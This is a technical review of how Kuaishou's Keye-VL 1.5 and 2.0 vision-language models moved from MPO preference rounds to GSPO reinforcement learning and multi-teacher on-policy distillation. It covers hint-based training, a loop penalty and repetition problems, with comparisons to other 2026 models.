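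Other developers often go straight from SFT to online training, with no offline preference stage. *Innovator-VL* (2026) and *LoopVL* (2026) both describe such pipelines. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) criticizes separate stages and combines on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning in a single loop. These reports show a change in practice, but they aren't evidence against Cascade RL because none of them tests whether an MPO stage would have helped. No independent group seems to have repeated the GPU-hour comparison.

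Offline preference training is still used in other forms. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2026) includes both GRPO and a short, 400-step RLAIF-V stage. MPO itself is still used for narrower tasks. *Goal-oriented Navigation Instruction Generation with Tour Video Priors* (2026) uses SFT and then MPO to train a model to write directions from a video. In their work on rubrics, Yu and colleagues use a simplified MPO that keeps the DPO and SFT losses but drops the quality loss, whose benefit was unclear in the InternVL2 experiments.

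## Keye-VL 1.5 and 2.0: from MPO rounds to online reinforcement learning and distillation

Kuaishou ended the training of its first Keye-VL with repeated rounds of MPO on the model's own answers, but dropped those rounds in the next two versions. The company announced Keye-VL 1.5 on 28 August 2025, according to its model card, *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5* (2025). Keye-VL 2.0 followed in June 2026.

| | Keye-VL | Keye-VL 1.5 | Keye-VL 2.0 |
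|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion, 3 billion active per token |
| MPO | Before reasoning training and at the end | Before reasoning training | None named |
| Online method | GRPO | GSPO | GSPO |
| Last step | Rounds of MPO | Reinforcement learning for alignment | Distillation from 13 teachers |
| Main measure against repetition | Looping answers as rejected answers | Human editing of repetitive training solutions | Penalty on tokens from where the loop begins |

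### What MPO adds in version 1.5

For the first Keye-VL, most MPO pairs were text from other models. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* describes a stage that relies more on the model's own answers. The team took about 426,000 examples (250,000 from open datasets, 150,000 text-only and 26,000 with human annotations), had Keye-VL 1.5 answer each several times, and used reward-model scores and the annotations to pair good answers with bad ones.

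The team also published a comparison of MPO with SFT, which was missing for the first version. The average below is over the tests in OpenCompass, a collection of general tests. Each MPO run presumably started from the SFT model in the row above it.

| Training | Average | MathVista | MMMU | MMVet | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 15,000 samples | 67.2 | 63.5 | 56.4 | 59.1 | 82.7 |
| MPO, 15,000 samples | 69.3 | 67.0 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 83.2 |
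| SFT, 128,000 samples | 67.8 | 65.7 | 57.4 | 54.8 | 86.6 |
| MPO, 128,000 samples | 70.3 | 68.4 | 58.3 | 62.3 | 85.7 |
| Cold start | 75.3 | 76.4 | 68.3 | 62.9 | 86.1 |
| Cold start, improved solutions | 76.3 | 77.6 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 85.7 |
| GSPO | 79.4 | 81.3 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 85.7 |
| GSPO with hints | 80.1 | 82.6 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 85.1 |

MPO added 2.1 points at the smaller size and 2.5 at the larger, while increasing the SFT data more than eightfold added only 0.6. The team writes that MPO improved results on every test, but four of the 18 scores fell, by at most 0.9 points. The table has no run with extra SFT on the chosen answers, so we can't tell from it how much the rejected answers contributed.

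The reasoning stage added more. Its cold start, which is SFT on long worked solutions, scored 5.0 points above the better MPO run, and GSPO added about 3 more points. The reasoning stage also used different data, so the gains can't be credited to the training methods alone, but they help explain why the team put its later effort into this stage.

### The Keye reward model

The team built its reward model from the first Keye-VL. The model reads a question and two answers and decides which answer is better, either directly or after assessing both on nine qualities, including correctness, relevance and redundancy.

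Its training began with SFT on R1-Reward (an open preference dataset), MMPR and human-labelled answers from the first Keye-VL. The resulting model preferred longer answers, so the team finished the SFT with pairs in which the better answer was shorter. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for giving the right verdict in the right format. For this stage, the team removed pairs whose answers differed greatly in length.

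The short-answer pairs counteract the existing bias but could, if overdone, teach the model that shorter is better. Removing pairs with large length differences makes length a weaker clue in either direction. The order therefore makes sense, but the team does not publish the reward model's accuracy or its length bias before and after these measures.

Style could still be a shortcut for telling right answers from wrong ones, as it could for Skywork-VL Reward, because some of the reinforcement learning examples pair a wrong answer from the first Keye-VL with a right one from a larger model.

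### Repeating the cold start and GSPO

Version 1.5 still trains in rounds, but each round now consists of SFT and GSPO:

1. Train the cold-start model with GSPO.
2. Have the resulting model answer the cold-start questions again. Where the reward model prefers a new solution to the stored one, replace the stored one.
3. Train a new cold-start model on the updated solutions.
4. Use it to select questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and run GSPO on those.

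OpenVLThinker also passes solutions from one round to the next. The Keye team's version keeps an old solution unless the new one scores higher, which preserves good solutions but makes the data depend on how the reward model scores them.

Human editors now do some of the work that the MPO rounds did. When a solution reaches the right result through faulty or repetitive reasoning, they correct the steps and cut the repetition, and the edited solution goes into the cold-start data. The edited solution gives the model an example of clean reasoning, but not an example of repetition to avoid.

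Replacing solutions raised the cold-start model's average from 75.3 to 76.3. In a separate experiment on the first Keye-VL, a model given one run of reinforcement learning averaged 60.4 on mathematics tests, while one that also went through a round of improved solutions and then a second run averaged 62.2. The second model had both more reinforcement learning and better solutions, so the experiment does not separate their effects. A single long run with the same total compute would have been the natural control.

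### Hints for questions the model always gets wrong

GSPO gives the model no training signal on questions it always gets wrong, so the Keye team added a hint after such questions to make them easier.

The hints have five levels. The first names the relevant concept or image feature, and the second suggests a strategy, such as setting up coordinates. The third names a formula or theorem, the fourth gives the first step, and the fifth gives the full solution. The team moves up the levels until the model answers correctly, then trains it on the answers from that level. To check the levels, the team tried each on about 8,000 questions, with four attempts per question.

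| Hint | Questions with no correct attempt (%) | Average correct attempts out of four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 1.62 |
| Concept | 13.4 | 2.53 |
| Strategy | 12.3 | 2.66 |
| Formula or tool | 10.1 | 2.70 |
| First step | 9.0 | 2.87 |
| Full solution | 0.2 | 3.96 |

With the vaguest hint, the model solves almost half of the questions it had failed, and the next three hints add little. Many failures must therefore come from focusing on the wrong thing, which a reminder can fix. Giving the full solution is nearly useless for GSPO, because almost every attempt is then correct and the advantages vanish again.

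With hints, the general average rose by 0.7 points and the MathVista score by 1.3. The team does not say whether the hint stays in the prompt during the update. If it does, the model trains with help that users won't provide; otherwise, it trains on answers it would rarely have written without the hint, which brings back some of the problems of offline data.

### Reinforcement learning takes over the last step

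The last stage of version 1.5, alignment by reinforcement learning, serves many of the same purposes as the MPO rounds. It uses GSPO with rewards from rules, a multimodal model acting as judge, and the Keye reward model. About 40,000 of its prompts each combine two to six requirements, such as format, keywords or style. Another 12,000 mathematics and logic questions specify three to five steps, and the judge checks whether the reasoning follows them.

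The team tested this stage on the first Keye-VL, which had already been through the MPO rounds. With reasoning on, scores rose by 4.4 to 6.5 points on four tests of instruction following and by 1.4 to 4.2 points on four tests of mathematics and logic. The MPO rounds had therefore left room for improvement. But the team did not try further MPO rounds on the same prompts, so the result doesn't show that online training works better than more MPO rounds would.

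In one human evaluation, however, version 1.5 was less fluent than the first Keye-VL. On 200 video questions, scored from 1 to 5, it averaged 4.59 for fluency, 0.24 points lower than the first version, though it scored 0.57 points higher for correctness. If an answer that collapses into repetition scores 1, at most about 10% of version 1.5's answers could have collapsed, compared with at most about 4% of the first version's. Awkward wording could also explain the whole drop. The team published no repetition rate, which would have shown whether repetition contributed.

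### Version 2.0: thirteen teachers and one student

Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) names no MPO or DPO stage. It mentions preference-oriented alignment by reinforcement learning but does not describe it. Training now addresses faulty reasoning mainly through the GSPO rewards. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, checks both the reasoning steps and the result against verified solutions to catch correct answers that rest on bad reasoning.

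The larger change is how the model acquires specialist skills. For version 1.5, the team trained an expert in reading text and merged its weights into the main model, which raised the average on five tests from 78.3 to 84.5. Merging worked less well when the expert had trained for too long and moved too far from the main model. For version 2.0, Kuaishou trained 13 specialists with reinforcement learning, in areas such as mathematics, counting, video, safety and tool use, and used on-policy distillation to teach their skills to one student. It works as follows:

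1. A router sends each prompt to the specialist that best fits it.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. At every position, the teacher reads the prompt and the student's answer so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. The method lists the $k$ most likely tokens under each model and keeps those on both lists.
5. It compares the two models' probabilities for the shared tokens to get an advantage, then updates the student.

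If $\Omega_t$ is the set of shared tokens at position $t$, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student, the advantage is

$$A_t = \sum_{u \in \Omega_t} \bar\pi_\theta(u)\,\big[\log \pi_T(u) - \log \pi_\theta(u)\big], \qquad \bar\pi_\theta(u) = \frac{\pi_\theta(u)}{\sum_{z \in \Omega_t} \pi_\theta(z)}$$

The advantage measures how much more likely each shared token is under the teacher than under the student, averaged over the shared tokens and weighted by the student's probabilities. If the lists share no tokens, the advantage is zero. Restricting the comparison to shared tokens keeps very improbable tokens, whose log-probabilities can be extreme, from dominating the update.

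Suppose a photograph shows seven boats. The student gives "six" 60% and "seven" 30%, while the teacher gives them 15% and 80%, and no other token is on both lists. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the advantage is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{0.15}{0.60} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log\tfrac{0.80}{0.30} \approx -0.60$$

This formula gives an advantage of −0.60 whichever number the student wrote, so the update would lower the probability of "seven" too, although the teacher prefers it. When the advantage doesn't depend on the token written, the updates largely cancel over many samples, and the student can't learn which token to prefer. On-policy distillation usually computes the advantage from only the token the student wrote, which gives −1.39 for "six" and +0.98 for "seven". Kuaishou's training code presumably does something similar that the published formula leaves out.

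### Why a teacher may encourage a loop

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a group mainly at the University of Hong Kong, found in *Mismatch Matters* that a good teacher model often doesn't reject looping answers. They distilled text-only Qwen3 models on mathematics, and one student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of answers containing loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards.

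The teacher scores each token given the text before it, so once a sentence has appeared several times, another copy is the most likely continuation for the teacher too. After sixteen repetitions, the divergence between teacher and student had fallen by a factor of 63. When the team gave the teacher the start of a student's loop and let it continue, the teacher kept looping in 93% of cases. In Kuaishou's formula, such tokens would be on both lists with nearly equal probabilities, so their advantage would be close to zero.

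Training can favor tokens with zero advantage if most other tokens have a slightly negative advantage. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that when the loss averages over the length of the answer, a student can lower its average penalty by adding filler. Kuaishou's loss also divides by length.

Yu and colleagues also question the focus on agreement. In their experiments, much of the useful signal came from tokens that the teacher favours but the student rarely generates. Training only on these tokens raised average accuracy from 6.9% to 18.3%. Kuaishou's overlap rule discards any such tokens that fall outside the student's list. Keye-VL may lose less of this signal, because at least its image specialists started from a common checkpoint and probably still resemble the student.

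The problem also occurs in other setups. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that repetition and cut-off answers became much more common while Intern-S2-Preview was learning by distillation, even as its task scores rose modestly. Researchers disagree about the cause. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces some cases to a mismatch between the tokens that the teacher and student use to end an answer. The student then learns not to stop and fills the remaining space. Cui, Yan and Luo (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, attribute the problem to the teacher implicitly rewarding behaviour that it would rarely show itself. They found that leaving unhealthy answers out of the update reduced the collapse, as did starting from a model that had been through SFT.

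### Penalizing only the loop

Kuaishou's remedy is to find the position $\tau$ where the answer collapses into repetition and subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from there on:

$$\hat A_t = \tilde A_t - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[t \ge \tau]$$

Here $\tilde A_t$ is the advantage after an adjustment that gives formatting tokens less weight and perception or reasoning tokens more.

The table shows the weight each method puts on each token's log-probability in a 1,000-token answer that reasons soundly for 699 tokens and starts looping at token 700. The distillation weights are shown before the loss divides by length. Kuaishou does not publish $\lambda$, so the example assumes 0.5. It also assumes that the teacher's advantage averages −0.02 before the loop and 0 inside it. For the preference pair, $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has just begun. The two methods' scales are not comparable, so only the pattern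 across the answer can be compared.

| Method | Tokens 1–699 | Tokens 700–1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer in a preference pair | −0.05 each | −0.05 each |
| Distillation without the penalty | −0.02 on average | 0 |
| Distillation with the penalty | −0.02 on average | −0.5 each |

The preference pair penalizes all 1,000 tokens equally, although 699 of them are sound. In practice, the sound tokens receive an even larger share of the gradient, because the model is nearly certain of the tokens in the loop, and near-certain tokens have tiny gradients. If the model assigns typical tokens a probability of 80% before the loop and 99.9% inside it, over 99% of the gradient falls on the sound tokens. The chosen answer offsets this only where it contains similar steps.

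Distillation without the penalty rewards the loop slightly, since the 301 zeros raise the answer's average advantage from −0.020 to −0.014. The penalty lowers the average to −0.164 and applies only to tokens in the loop. The gradient is still small on near-certain tokens, so most of the effect comes from the first few tokens of the loop, where the student could still have chosen a different token. Because a token that breaks out of the loop at position 900 would get the same penalty as one that continues it, the formula is better at training the student to avoid loops than to escape them.

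Preference pairs have the advantage of showing what to write instead. They also let a judge reject an answer that repeats the same idea in new words, where the repetition has no clear starting point. Developers could confine the difference between the two answers to the ending by keeping the first 699 tokens, sampling a new continuation, and pairing it with the looping one. The shared tokens then cancel in the DPO loss, as they do in Dropout NTP pairs.

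Kuaishou gives no evidence that its penalty works. It publishes no run without the penalty, no repetition rates, and no description of how it finds $\tau$. It also publishes no run without the distillation. Version 2.0 scores far higher than 1.5 on Video-MMMU (80.0 against 66.0) and lower on MMStar (75.9 against 80.5), but it has a different and much larger language model. Work on text models gives good reason to think that distillation needs some protection against loops, but it is unclear whether this penalty is better than dropping looping answers altogether.

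### Distillation and DPO in one framework

*Same Semantics, Different Paths*, from August 2026, compares on-policy distillation with DPO on a task where a model reads long texts as images of pages to save tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.6 on questions about the texts when it received them as text, but only 35.1 when it received them as images. The researchers used the model's behaviour with text input to train its behaviour with images.

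In distillation, the model answers from the image, and the same model, given the text input, scores each token of that answer. DPO uses the answer from the text as the chosen response and the answer from the image as the rejected one. The main scores are nearly equal, at 54.0 for distillation and 53.8 for DPO, but DPO used more than three times as much data.

| Training examples | SFT | DPO | Distillation |
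|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45.4 | 43.3 | 49.9 |
| 30,000 | | 50.3 | 54.0 |
| 100,000 | 48.4 | 53.8 | |

With equal data, distillation leads by 6.6 and then 3.8 points. It takes more compute per example because the model has to write a new answer each time, so the researchers did not run it on 100,000 examples. They report no GPU hours, so it is unclear which method performs better for a fixed amount of compute.

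They conclude that feedback on each token suits finding facts in a long text, and that comparing whole answers suits reasoning and memory. The Qwen3-VL-8B scores fit this, though again with unequal data. Distillation was better at finding facts (89.3 to 83.0), and DPO was better at reasoning (44.2 to 40.7). On InternVL3.5-8B the pattern reverses, with DPO slightly better at finding facts and distillation better at reasoning (13.5 to 8.5). Distillation also used fresh answers while DPO used stored ones, so online DPO would have been a closer match. The study did not combine the methods or measure repetition.

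### Preference pairs in other 2026 models

MPO is still in use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (April 2026) describes a model for text, images, video and audio with the same total and active parameter counts as Keye-VL 2.0. After SFT, the model goes through five more stages, starting with MPO and followed by online training on text, on images, on all inputs together, and on text again. The MPO pairs come from sampled answers to image questions, sorted by whether the result is correct. The online stages use a form of GSPO, so MPO comes before GSPO, as in InternVL3.5.

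NVIDIA describes MPO as a DPO loss plus a quality loss and does not mention the SFT loss. If NVIDIA did leave it out, it dropped the part that accounted for most of MPO's improvement over plain DPO in InternVL2. The report is further evidence that developers still use MPO, but it has no run without MPO to test whether the method still helps.

Apertus 1.5 and MiniCPM-V 4.5 still include a training stage on preference pairs, while Innovator-VL, LoopVL and Intern-S2-Preview, like Keye-VL 2.0, list no such stage. These models are too few to show how common preference pairs are, but they show that a pairwise stage is now optional. Yu and colleagues report that on-policy distillation has spread to several large open models, including Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

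Repetition loops also persist after both MPO and online training. When NVIDIA limited Nemotron's reasoning to about 13,000 tokens before it had to answer, the MathVista score rose from 80.3 to 82.8 and the Video-MME score from 67.5 to 70.3. The team thinks part of this gain comes from cutting off loops on unfamiliar tasks.
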